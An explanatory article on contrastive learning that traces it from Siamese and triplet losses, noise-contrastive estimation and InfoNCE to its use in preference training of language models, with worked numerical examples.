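# Contrastive Learning, from Representation Learning to Preference and Safety Training

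## What contrastive learning is

Contrastive learning trains a machine learning model by comparing examples. At each step, the model scores a good example and a bad one, and training adjusts the model until the good example's score is clearly higher. The method developed in representation learning, which aims to turn photographs, words or sounds into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Developers of language models now use nearly the same arithmetic on pairs of answers, where people preferred one answer to the other.

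Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020), in *Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe contrastive learning as "learning by comparing" and date its central idea to the 1990s or earlier. A loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a contrastive loss as one that depends on how two or more examples compare, whereas an ordinary loss takes each example by itself. This definition covers both representation learning and preference and safety training.

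### Two photographs of one person and one of another

Suppose a phone has to recognise its owner, and we have one photograph of her indoors, another of her outdoors in harsh light, and a third of her brother. The indoor photograph is the anchor, which the other two are compared with. The outdoor photograph is the positive, because it shows the same person, and the photograph of her brother is the negative.

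A network converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), a face recognition system from Google, used 128 numbers per face. The score of two photographs is a number computed from their embeddings, and a high score means a good match. A common choice of score is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses it for both positive and negative pairs.

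FaceNet measured squared distance instead, with a different loss from the one below. For embeddings scaled to length one, as FaceNet's were, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the inner product, so either can be computed from the other. In a sample of faces under varying light and pose, Schroff and colleagues found that a squared-distance threshold of 1.1, equivalent to an inner product of 0.45, separated every same-person pair from every different-person pair. The phone can apply such a threshold to people who never appeared in the training data.

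Contrastive learning requires a rule for which items count as similar. The rule can come from identity labels, as in FaceNet, or from the data alone, such as by treating two different crops of the same photograph as a positive pair. According to *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), positives should keep the relevant information in the anchor, and negatives should contain different information. The rule therefore determines what the embedding ignores. If positives show the same person in different lighting, the network learns to ignore the lighting. If every positive pair came from one camera and every negative from another, the network could reduce the loss by recognising cameras.

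### The simplest comparison loss

Write s⁺ for the score of the anchor with the positive and s⁻ for its score with the negative. The simplest smooth loss on the two is

L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of zero becomes 0.5, a large positive difference becomes nearly 1, and a large negative difference becomes nearly 0. The result is used as the model's probability that the positive belongs above the negative, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

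Let the scores be 2 and 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. (Inner products of length-one embeddings never exceed 1, so practitioners divide them by a small number called the temperature. Raw scores of 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1 become 2 and 1.)

Training uses the gradient of the loss to move the model in a direction that lowers it. The derivative of the loss with respect to s⁺ is −(1 − σ(s⁺ − s⁻)), which here is −0.27, and the derivative with respect to s⁻ is +0.27. A gradient descent step on the scores therefore raises s⁺ and lowers s⁻ by the same amount. Changing each score by 0.27 would take them to 2.27 and 0.73, widen the gap from 1 to 1.54, and cut the loss from 0.31 to 0.19. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes using the same loss to rank web pages and pictures its gradients as forces that push the more relevant page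 up and the less relevant page down by equal amounts.

The push weakens as the pair comes into order.

| Gap s⁺ − s⁻ | Probability of the right order | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The logistic loss for a tie is log 2, or 0.69, so training keeps pulling tied examples apart. A pair in badly wrong order gets a push close to 1, but never more. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) gives formulas that show how other losses differ. The exponential loss pushes with strength e^(−gap), which is 148 at a gap of −5, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss, so one mislabelled pair could outweigh all the others in a training step. The hinge loss pushes with constant strength until the gap reaches a chosen margin and then stops,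 whereas the logistic loss never stops completely.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of −8 and −9 give the same loss of 0.31 as scores of 2 and 1. Lambert, who derives the same loss for reward models (networks that score answers by predicted human preference), points out that adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. A low loss is therefore evidence that the positive ranks above the negative, but not that the positive is good.

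The equal pushes act on the scores, but training can only change the network's weights, and the same weights produce every score. An update for this one pair therefore also shifts the scores of other photographs, and s⁺ and s⁻ may move by different amounts. The formula above is the single-negative case of InfoNCE, a loss for picking the one positive out of a set that can hold many negatives.

### Learning from labels

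Ordinary supervised learning trains a model on individual examples, each labeled with the correct answer. Earlier face recognition networks learned to classify photographs into a fixed list of known people, and engineers then used an inner layer of the network as the embedding. Schroff and colleagues objected that this layer might not work for people outside the list and that it often contained thousands of numbers. They trained the embedding directly and reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test, which was a record at the time. They also used at least 100 million face images of about 8 million people and did not directly compare their loss with others, so it is hard to tell how much the loss contributed to the record.

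Training a classifier raises the probability of the right label and lowers the probabilities of the wrong ones, but no one has chosen a particular wrong answer to compare with the right one. A language model that learns by imitation also has no chosen wrong answer to compare with, and the consequences are larger because of what a language model assigns probabilities to.

### The probability of a response

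Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these probabilities along the way, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

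Here π is the model and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1. The logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which add up to a log-probability of −2.30. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. For example, a response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability of −10.5.

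The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, whereas embedding scores have no fixed total. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising A to 0.6 must lower the combined probability of B and C by 0.1. Lowering B to 0.1 instead frees 0.2, which may go to A, C, or both. A real language model has far too many possible responses to list, so a developer who lowers the probability of one bad answer cannot check them all to see where that probability went.

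### Imitation, and what it leaves out

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on prompts paired with good responses. Lambert explains that the loss is still the negative log-probability of the text, but developers mask out the prompt so that only the response counts. The model learns to imitate the good responses, and the data contains no bad ones. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training language models, says that fine-tuning teaches form and preference tuning teaches taste.

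To see how imitation affects bad answers, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that has a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt. They trained only on the chosen responses but tracked the log-probabilities of both. The two rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones. They attribute this to the loss having no penalty for rejected responses. Because probabilities sum to one, some outputs had to become less likely, but nothing in the loss required these to be the rejected responses. Two replies to the same question share a subject and a conversational form, so learning to produce one partly involves learning to produce the other.

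*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger result. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. But training the original model on pairs, with a three-heading answer as the chosen response and a two-heading answer as the rejected one, raised the average to 81.1. This training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the logistic loss to pairs of responses.

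Neither answer in the pair had as many headings as the model already wrote. The model learned the direction of the change, from two headings to three, and kept adding more. When Geng and colleagues reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1 headings, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed near its starting value, at 6.1. The increase therefore depended on which answer in the pair was preferred. This shows that comparison can carry a model beyond its examples. It is also slightly alarming, because the pairs held no information about where to stop, and the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading.

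The effect is much smaller on ordinary text. Geng and colleagues trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of answers from weaker models. Imitating the chosen answers cut its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while preference training on the same pairs raised it to 64.5, a gain of 0.6 points over the starting model. Most of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from the drop caused by imitation.

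### Keeping a model near its starting point

If comparison can run on past any sensible stopping point, developers need a way to measure how far a model has gone. Their vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning. The language model in training is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy from before preference training is the reference model, π_ref. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

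KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives the earlier answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.04. A policy that puts almost all its probability on A, at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, has a divergence of 0.60.

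"Distance" is a loose word for this, because swapping the two models changes the result, to 1.28 in the last case. With the policy written first, each response counts in proportion to how often the policy produces it, so the measure grows fastest when the policy favours text that was very unlikely under the reference model. Dropping an answer that the reference model often gave increases it comparatively little. Nobody can compute the full sum for a real language model, so engineers sample responses from the policy and average the logarithm of the ratio.

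Researchers can thus use the same loss, −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), to train embeddings of photographs and to change how a language model behaves. How much of what they learned from the first use applies to the second?

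## Learning from pairs and from noise, 1992 to 2018

Researchers developed contrastive losses for two purposes. Some wanted networks that place similar things close together, and found that they also had to keep dissimilar things apart. Others wanted to fit probability models whose normalizing constant they could not compute, and avoided computing it by training the model to distinguish real data from artificial noise. The InfoNCE loss of 2018 belongs to both traditions, and most later claims about contrastive learning in general are about InfoNCE.

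### Agreement without a teacher

In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton trained a network without supplying the correct outputs. They gave two modules, each a small network, different but related parts of an input, such as neighbouring patches of an image, and trained them to produce outputs that agree. Neighbouring patches have common causes in the world, so an output both modules can agree on probably reflects such a cause. The images were random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that show a curved surface only when a viewer combines them. The modules learned to extract the depth of the surface with no prior knowledge of a third dimension.

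A companion paper by Becker and Hinton, *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explains why they did not simply minimise the squared difference between the two outputs. That usually leads both modules to produce the same constant, whatever the input. The agreement is then perfect and the output is useless. This failure is collapse, and any method that rewards agreement needs some protection against it. Becker and Hinton maximised

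I = ½ log [ V(a + b) / V(a − b) ],

where a and b are the two outputs and V is the variance over the training examples. A high value requires outputs that differ little from each other but vary a lot from one input to the next, which a constant cannot do. If a and b are copies of one Gaussian signal with independent noise, I equals the mutual information between the signal and the average of the two outputs, that is, how much the average reveals about the signal.

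This method uses no negatives, and some later image methods also prevent collapse without them. It worked well on its small problem. One version predicted the depth of a patch from the two patches on each side. On cubic surfaces it learned the weights −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131, close to the best possible weights of −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167.

### Twin networks for signatures

When the data is labeled, a developer can show the network pairs that should not match. Bromley, Guyon and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories did this to catch forged signatures in *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (1994). They wanted a record of each customer's signature that fitted into 80 bytes on the magnetic strip of a credit card. A Siamese network is two copies of one network with the same weights. Each copy turns one signature into a list of features, and the pair's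 score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is their inner product after each is scaled to length one.

The target score was 1 for two genuine signatures by the same person, and −0.9 or −1 when one was a forgery. Bromley and colleagues made as many as 7,701 training pairs from 982 genuine signatures and 402 forgeries. They tested their best network on 532 genuine signatures and 424 forgeries. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the forgeries, it accepted 95.5% of the genuine signatures. The forgers were volunteers, many recruited in company cafeterias. Some practised and others made little effort, so the network might catch a smaller share of forgeries by a motivated thief.

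The fixed targets cannot all be met when signatures from more than two people are compared. One pair in ten combined genuine signatures by two different people, and these pairs also counted as forgeries, but three people's signatures cannot all point in opposite directions from one another. The best arrangement of three puts them 120 degrees apart, at a cosine of −0.5, and the loss would still penalise it. It makes more sense to require only that different things be far enough apart.

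### The margin loss

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, wrote that requirement into a loss. Let D be the distance between the embeddings of two items, and let Y be 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar pair. The loss for the pair is

L = (1 − Y) · ½ D² + Y · ½ [max(0, m − D)]².

The margin m is the distance beyond which a dissimilar pair adds nothing to the loss. If m = 1.25, a similar pair at distance 0.8 has a loss of ½ × 0.8², or 0.32. A dissimilar pair at the same distance is 0.45 short of the margin, so its loss is ½ × 0.45², or about 0.10. A dissimilar pair at distance 1.5 has a loss of zero.

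Hadsell and colleagues compare the gradients to springs. The spring between similar items pulls them together with a force equal to their distance, here 0.8. The spring between dissimilar items pushes them apart with a force equal to the amount by which their distance falls short of the margin, here 0.45. This force is greatest when the two items coincide and falls to zero at the margin. Each item has many springs, and training moves the whole system towards equilibrium.

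If the loss contained only similar pairs, the network could make every distance zero by giving all inputs the same embedding. Hadsell and colleagues state that training usually ends in this collapsed solution. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun had made the same argument a year earlier in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*. They added that normalised probability models avoid the problem because raising the probability of one pair lowers that of others. Language models are normalised in this way, so they can learn by imitation alone without collapsing, but embedding networks are not and need something else to keep their outputs apart.

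For their first experiment, Hadsell and colleagues took 3,000 images of the handwritten digit 4 and 3,000 of the digit 9. They treated each image as similar to its five nearest neighbours by pixel distance and dissimilar to all the rest, which gave 30,000 similar pairs and about 18 million dissimilar ones. The network mapped each image to a point on a plane. On about 2,000 test images, the 4s and 9s fell into two somewhat overlapping regions, although the training pairs carried no digit labels. The images on the plane were arranged mainly by the slant of the handwriting.

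The rule was crude because it counted an image's sixth-nearest neighbour as dissimilar, even if the two were nearly identical 4s. It also failed when Hadsell and colleagues added copies of every digit shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels in each direction. Shifted copies of one digit have few pixels in common, so the rule did not label them similar, and the map split into five clusters, one for each position. The researchers then labelled every image as similar to its own shifted copies and to those of its neighbours. The clusters disappeared, and the copies of each digit ended up close together. Both runs used the same loss, so the change came from the choice of pairs.

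### Triplets, and which negatives to use

The margin loss looks at one pair at a time and pulls every similar pair towards distance zero. The developers of FaceNet argued that this asks too much: it presses all photographs of a person onto a single point, though they differ in pose and light. Schroff and colleagues therefore compared three items at once. Their triplet loss is

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α),

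where d is the squared distance, a, p and n are the anchor, the positive and the negative, and α is a margin, which they set to 0.2. With the positive at 0.9 and the negative at 1.0, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the negative is at 1.1, even though the positive is still at 0.9. Only the difference between the two distances counts, as in the logistic loss on a pair of scores.

A batch of 1,800 photographs, 40 per person, contains over 120 million triplets, because each anchor has 39 possible positives and 1,760 possible negatives. Most of these triplets already satisfy the margin and contribute nothing to training. Schroff and colleagues therefore looked for hard negatives, the faces of other people that lie closest to the anchor. They searched only within the current batch, because searching the whole training set would have been too slow and would have turned up mainly mislabelled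 and badly photographed faces.

Even within a batch, using the very hardest negatives could collapse the model early in training. A likely reason is that collapse lowers the loss on these triplets. If all embeddings coincide, both distances are zero and the loss equals the margin α, which is 0.2. If a negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, the loss is above 0.2. Schroff and colleagues avoided the problem by using "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin. The loss on these triplets is between 0 and 0.2, so collapse would raise it. Training that pushes negatives away can therefore still collapse if the negatives are badly chosen.

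### Fitting a model without adding up its probabilities

Statisticians came to use comparison while working on a different problem. Suppose a model assigns every possible image a positive number, larger for more plausible images. Turning these numbers into probabilities requires dividing each one by their sum over all possible images. Even at 10 by 10 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible images, too many to add up. Training cannot skip the division and just raise the numbers for the observed images, because the model could then improve its score without limit by making every number larger.

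In 2005, Noah Smith and Jason Eisner's *Contrastive Estimation* proposed making the sum smaller by comparing each observed sentence only with a neighbourhood of slightly damaged versions, such as those with two adjacent words swapped. "The old dog sleeps" has three such swaps. If the model gives the real sentence a score of 6 and the swapped ones 1, 2 and 1, the real sentence has a probability of 6/10 within its neighbourhood. Training raises that probability, and to do so the model has to learn what makes the real order better, such as that adjectives tend to come before nouns. Smith and Eisner used the method to learn parts of speech from unlabelled text and a dictionary, and it beat the standard technique, expectation maximisation, with the same features.

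*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) replaced the damaged sentences with samples from a noise distribution that the researcher chooses. A classifier learns to separate the real data from the noise, and the researcher can then compute the density of the data from the trained classifier. The density p(u) is the probability of an item u, or the probability per unit of volume if u is continuous.

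Mix equal numbers of real items, which follow an unknown density p_data, and noise items, which follow a known density p_noise. If someone picks an item u from the mixture, the probability that it is real is

q(u) = p_data(u) / [p_data(u) + p_noise(u)].

Suppose a classifier trained with the logistic loss outputs h for input u. If a share q of the occurrences of u are real, its average loss on u is −q log h − (1 − q) log(1 − h). The derivative with respect to h is −q/h + (1 − q)/(1 − h), which is zero only at h = q. The classifier with the lowest average loss therefore outputs the probability above.

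Finally, we build the classifier from the density model we want to fit. Its score is s(u) = log p_model(u) − log p_noise(u), and its output is σ(s(u)) = p_model(u) / [p_model(u) + p_noise(u)]. This output can equal q(u) for every u only if p_model equals p_data, so training recovers the density without summing over all possible items.

A numerical example with two possible items shows the recovery. The researcher knows the noise column and trains the classifier on samples, but never sees the probabilities in the first column.

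| Item | True probability | Noise probability | Best classifier's answer | Odds of "real" × noise probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

The recovered probabilities add up to one even though the model isn't constrained to make them do so. If the model's values were too large by a factor of two, the classifier would give A a 0.86 probability of being real and B a 0.50 probability. It would then classify too many noise items as real, which would raise the loss. Comparison with noise therefore fixes the scale, which plain likelihood leaves undetermined. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) proved in a longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, that the true density is the only optimum, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.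 The proof requires that the noise can produce everything the data can, because the classifier cannot determine the density in regions where it has no noise to compare with the data.

With finite data, the type and amount of noise matter. If the noise looks nothing like the data, the classification is too easy and the model may learn little about the data's structure. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore recommend noise that resembles the data in some respect, and as much of it as the computer can handle. If the noise has the same distribution as the data and the model is normalised, using one noise sample per data point gives twice the squared error of maximum likelihood in large samples. Using ten reduces this to 1.1 times. As the amount of noise grows without limit, the choice of noise stops mattering. FaceNet's developers found by trial that the model learned little from easy negatives, which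 this theory partly explains.

### Negative sampling for words

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google simplified the method for word2vec, a system that learns an embedding for every word from the words that occur near it. Fully predicting a neighbouring word would require a sum over the whole vocabulary at every step. Negative sampling avoids this sum by training a logistic classifier to distinguish one true neighbour from a few random noise words, often between 5 and 20. The score of two words is the inner product of their vectors.

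Negative sampling leaves the noise density out of the score, and this changes what the score comes to mean. Let c be the given word, w a candidate neighbour and k the number of noise words. The best classifier still outputs the true probability that w is a real neighbour, now p(w | c) / [p(w | c) + k · p_noise(w)]. Setting σ(s) equal to this and solving for s gives

s(w, c) = log [ p(w | c) / p_noise(w) ] − log k.

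The score is therefore a log density ratio, shifted by a constant. It measures how much more often w occurs near c than in the noise, and it no longer gives the probability of w alone. This did not matter for word2vec, because Mikolov and colleagues wanted good embeddings and did not need the probabilities.

### Contrastive divergence is something else

Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence (2002) addresses the same problem of the incomputable sum as noise-contrastive estimation, but it doesn't train a classifier. One part of the log-likelihood gradient raises the model's score on the data, and the other lowers its score on samples drawn from the model itself. Drawing proper samples can require a very long random walk, so Hinton approximated the gradient by starting the walk at the data and stopping it after a few steps. Training therefore lowers the scores of samples from the changing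 model, whereas noise-contrastive estimation takes its samples from a fixed distribution with a known density. The word "contrastive" in Hinton's name for the method refers to a difference between two KL divergences. In simulations with one model that permits exact comparison, Gutmann and Hyvärinen found that their own method, noise-contrastive estimation, offered a better trade-off between accuracy and computing time than contrastive divergence.

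### InfoNCE

By 2018 the aim had shifted from fitting densities to learning features from unlabelled data of any kind. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) argued that predicting raw data wastes effort. An image may contain thousands of bits of detail, while a label that picks one of 1,024 categories contains only 10 bits. Their method, contrastive predictive coding, therefore predicts which embedding comes next instead of the data itself. One network turns each short stretch of a recording into an embedding, and another summarises the stretches so far into a context c. The model then uses c to pick the true continuation from N candidates. The other N − 1 come from elsewhere in the data.

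The loss for this choice is InfoNCE. With s⁺ for the score of the true continuation and s₁ to s_N for the scores of all candidates, including the true one,

L = −log [ e^(s⁺) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_N)) ].

Suppose the positive scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The model gives the positive a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If the negative scoring 1 were the only one, the probability would be 0.73 and the loss 0.31, as in the logistic loss on a pair. The downward push on each negative's score equals the probability the model gives that negative, which is 0.24 for the one scoring 1 and 0.09 for the one scoring 0. The upward push on the positive's score is their sum, 0.33. InfoNCE therefore puts more weight on the harder negative without a separate search for it, but it can only use the negatives in the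 set.

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the fraction by e^(s⁺) turns the loss into log(1 + Σ e^(s_j − s⁺)), where the sum runs over the negatives. For the three scores above, this is log(1 + 0.37 + 0.14), again 0.41. Research on learning distances had reached the same formula as research on learning from noise. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that if both items pass through the same network and the score is an inner product, this is a loss that Kihyuk Sohn had proposed in 2016 to extend the triplet loss to many negatives.

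### What the best score measures

The optimum follows from the same reasoning as for noise-contrastive estimation. Someone draws one candidate from p(x | c), the distribution of true continuations, and the others from p(x), the distribution of continuations in general, and then shuffles them. If candidate i is the true one, the probability of drawing this particular set is p(x_i | c) times the product of p(x_j) over all the others. Dividing by the product of p(x_j) over the whole set leaves the ratio p(x_i | c)/p(x_i). The correct probability that i is the positive is therefore its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. InfoNCE computes e^(s_i) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and the two agree when

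s(x, c) = log [ p(x | c) / p(x) ] + a constant that may depend on c.

The number of negatives does not appear in the result. As in word2vec, the score is a log density ratio, not a log-probability. Suppose a sound makes up 2% of speech overall but 40% of what follows a certain context. Its ratio is 20, and its log-ratio is 3.0. A sound that makes up 40% of speech everywhere is just as likely to come next, but its ratio is 1 and its log-ratio is 0. The score is high only when the context makes a candidate much more likely than usual. Researchers have since derived losses for preference training from InfoNCE, and log-ratios are central to them too.

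In noise-contrastive estimation, the classifier judges each item separately as real or noise, so the absolute level of its score matters. In InfoNCE, exactly one candidate is real and the model only has to rank the candidates against each other. Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the loss unchanged, as it does in the pairwise loss.

For speech, van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on 100 hours of unlabelled recordings, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its features. The classifier identified which of 41 speech sounds was present with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for standard hand-designed audio features and 74.6% for a network trained with labels throughout. The same three methods identified the speaker, out of 251 people, with 97.4%, 17.6% and 98.5% accuracy respectively. Accuracy on speech sounds depended heavily on how far ahead the network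 was trained to predict. Predicting 12 steps ahead gave the 64.6%, while predicting only 2 steps, or 20 milliseconds, gave 28.5%, close to the 27.6% of an untrained network. Nearby stretches of sound resemble each other in trivial ways, so a network can predict a short distance ahead without recognising any speech sounds.

### The bound on mutual information

Van den Oord and colleagues also offered an explanation of why the loss yields good features. The mutual information I(x; c) is the average of log [p(x | c)/p(x)] over true pairs. It is zero when the context reveals nothing about the continuation, and it grows as the continuation becomes more predictable from the context. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on it:

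I(x; c) ≥ log N − L,

where L is the average loss. A lower loss thus guarantees more mutual information. If the loss of 0.41 with three candidates were the average over all the data, the mutual information would be at least log 3 − 0.41, or 0.69 nats. A nat is the unit that belongs to natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.

In their appendix, van den Oord and colleagues derive the bound by putting the best score back into the loss. With r as the density ratio, the loss is the average of log [1 + (sum of r over the negatives)/r(x⁺)]. For a randomly drawn negative, the average of r is Σ p(x) · p(x | c)/p(x) = Σ p(x | c) = 1. The sum over N − 1 negatives is therefore about N − 1, and the loss is about the average of log [1 + (N − 1)/r(x⁺)]. That average is at least the average of log [N/r(x⁺)], which is log N − I(x; c). Rearranging gives the bound. A worse score raises the loss, so the bound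 still holds. Replacing the sum by its average is an approximation, but *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) includes an exact proof of the bound.

The loss L cannot fall below zero, so the bound log N − L cannot exceed log N, however much information the two items share. For N = 4,096, a batch size that the image method SimCLR later used, this ceiling is 8.3 nats. Doubling the number of candidates raises it by only 0.69 nats, so a bound of 20 nats would require about 485 million candidates in a single comparison. The estimate can also be too low when the ceiling is high enough to allow the true value. Ryu and colleagues calculate that when the true value is 2 bits, the bound can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates, although the ceiling is 2 bits. With 64 candidates, it can reach at most 1.93 bits.

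### Does more information make better features?

If mutual information explained the success of InfoNCE, the ceiling would be a serious defect, and a tighter bound should give better features. Part of this defect cannot be fixed. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. With at least 50 samples, such a method will almost always return less than about 2 log N + 5 nats. Here N counts all the samples, not just the candidates in one comparison, but the limit still grows only logarithmically. With a million samples, it is about 33 nats.

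Their argument is simplest for the KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q, of which mutual information is a special case. Suppose a method estimates this divergence from N samples of Q. A variant of Q can be defined in which each draw comes from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The divergence of P from this variant is at most log N. Yet at least a quarter of the time, N samples from the variant contain no draws from P and so look just like samples from Q. A method that must be right about the variant therefore cannot report more than log N for Q, even if the true value is enormous. Avoiding this limit requires either assuming something about the distribution or giving up the guarantee. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) constructed a family of bounds between InfoNCE, whose estimates are stable but too low, and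 alternatives that are less biased but more variable.

These results are about measuring information and leave open whether more of it would help. Tschannen and colleagues tested this by cutting images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and training networks to match the halves. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the digit from the features of the top half. When the classifier used raw pixels instead, its accuracy was about 85%.

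In one experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used invertible networks, which lose no information about their input. The mutual information between the features of an image's two halves is then the same for every setting of the weights, so training cannot increase it. Training with InfoNCE still improved classification. They then trained an invertible network of the same design to make classification as hard as possible. Its features kept all the information in the image but were worse for classification than raw pixels. Similarly, a compressed image file contains the whole picture in a form that a linear classifier can hardly use.

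They also varied the function that computes the score from two embeddings. A more flexible function can give a tighter bound, but the most flexible one they tried, a small neural network, produced features barely better than raw pixels. A simple product of the embeddings with a learned matrix produced clearly better features. All the InfoNCE values were near their ceiling, so the evidence that the better features came with a looser bound comes from a second estimator, which has no such ceiling. In another test, they trained two kinds of network to the same value of the bound. Convolutional networks, which are built for images, gave clearly better features than plain ones, although both kinds reach about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

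The experiments used small networks on half-digits, and they show only that high mutual information is not enough. Ryu and colleagues instead corrected the estimate of mutual information by adding the option that none of the candidates is the true one. This removes the free constant from the score, because the model must now decide whether even the best candidate is good enough. Their estimates became much more accurate, but the learned features did no better on later tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from learning density ratios in a structured form, as products of embeddings, and not from estimating mutual information accurately.

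This agrees with the explanation Tschannen and colleagues preferred, that InfoNCE works as a loss for learning distances. An inner product is a natural measure of similarity because it forces the network to arrange the embeddings so that a simple comparison suffices, but it is a poor score for estimating information because it is too rigid to fit most density ratios. The choice of negatives is also central to learning distances, whereas the bound on mutual information requires negatives drawn independently from the general distribution. Tschannen and colleagues proved that without this independence, InfoNCE is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound.

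The speech experiments had already broken that condition and achieved slightly higher accuracy. When van den Oord and colleagues drew negatives from a mixture of speakers, accuracy on speech sounds was 64.6%. It was 65.5% with negatives from the same speaker, which are not a fair sample of speech in general. When the mixture excluded the positive's own recording, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A likely reason is that a model can reject another person's voice without using the speech sounds, while a negative from the same recording shares the voice and background noise and differs mainly in what the person is saying.

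## Contrastive training on images and text, 2018 to today

Photographs contain shortcuts similar to the speaker's voice in the speech experiments. Researchers learned how much these shortcuts matter while building the first contrastive methods that rivalled training with labels.

### SimCLR

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, presented SimCLR, a method from Google for learning from unlabelled photographs. One training step on a batch of N images works like this:

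1. Make two altered copies, or views, of each image. Each view is a random crop, enlarged to full size, with random changes of colour and some blur.
2. Pass all 2N views through the encoder, the network whose features people will use later. The standard choice was ResNet-50, which outputs 2,048 numbers per image.
3. Pass these features through a projection head, a small extra network that outputs 128 numbers, and scale the result to length one.
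4. Take each view in turn as the anchor. The other view of the same image is its positive, and the remaining 2N − 2 views in the batch are its negatives.
5. Divide all inner products by the temperature, compute the InfoNCE loss, average it over the anchors and update both networks.

With a batch of 8,192 images, each anchor has 16,382 negatives, and nobody has to search for them.

After training, the developers discard the projection head. A linear classifier was over 10 percentage points more accurate on the features entering the head than on those leaving it. Chen and colleagues suspected that the head removes whatever differs between two views, including information a later task may need. To test this, they added rotation to the alterations and tried to predict, from each set of features, which of four angles had been used. Accuracy was 67.6% with the features before the head and 25.6%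 with those after it, where chance is 25%.

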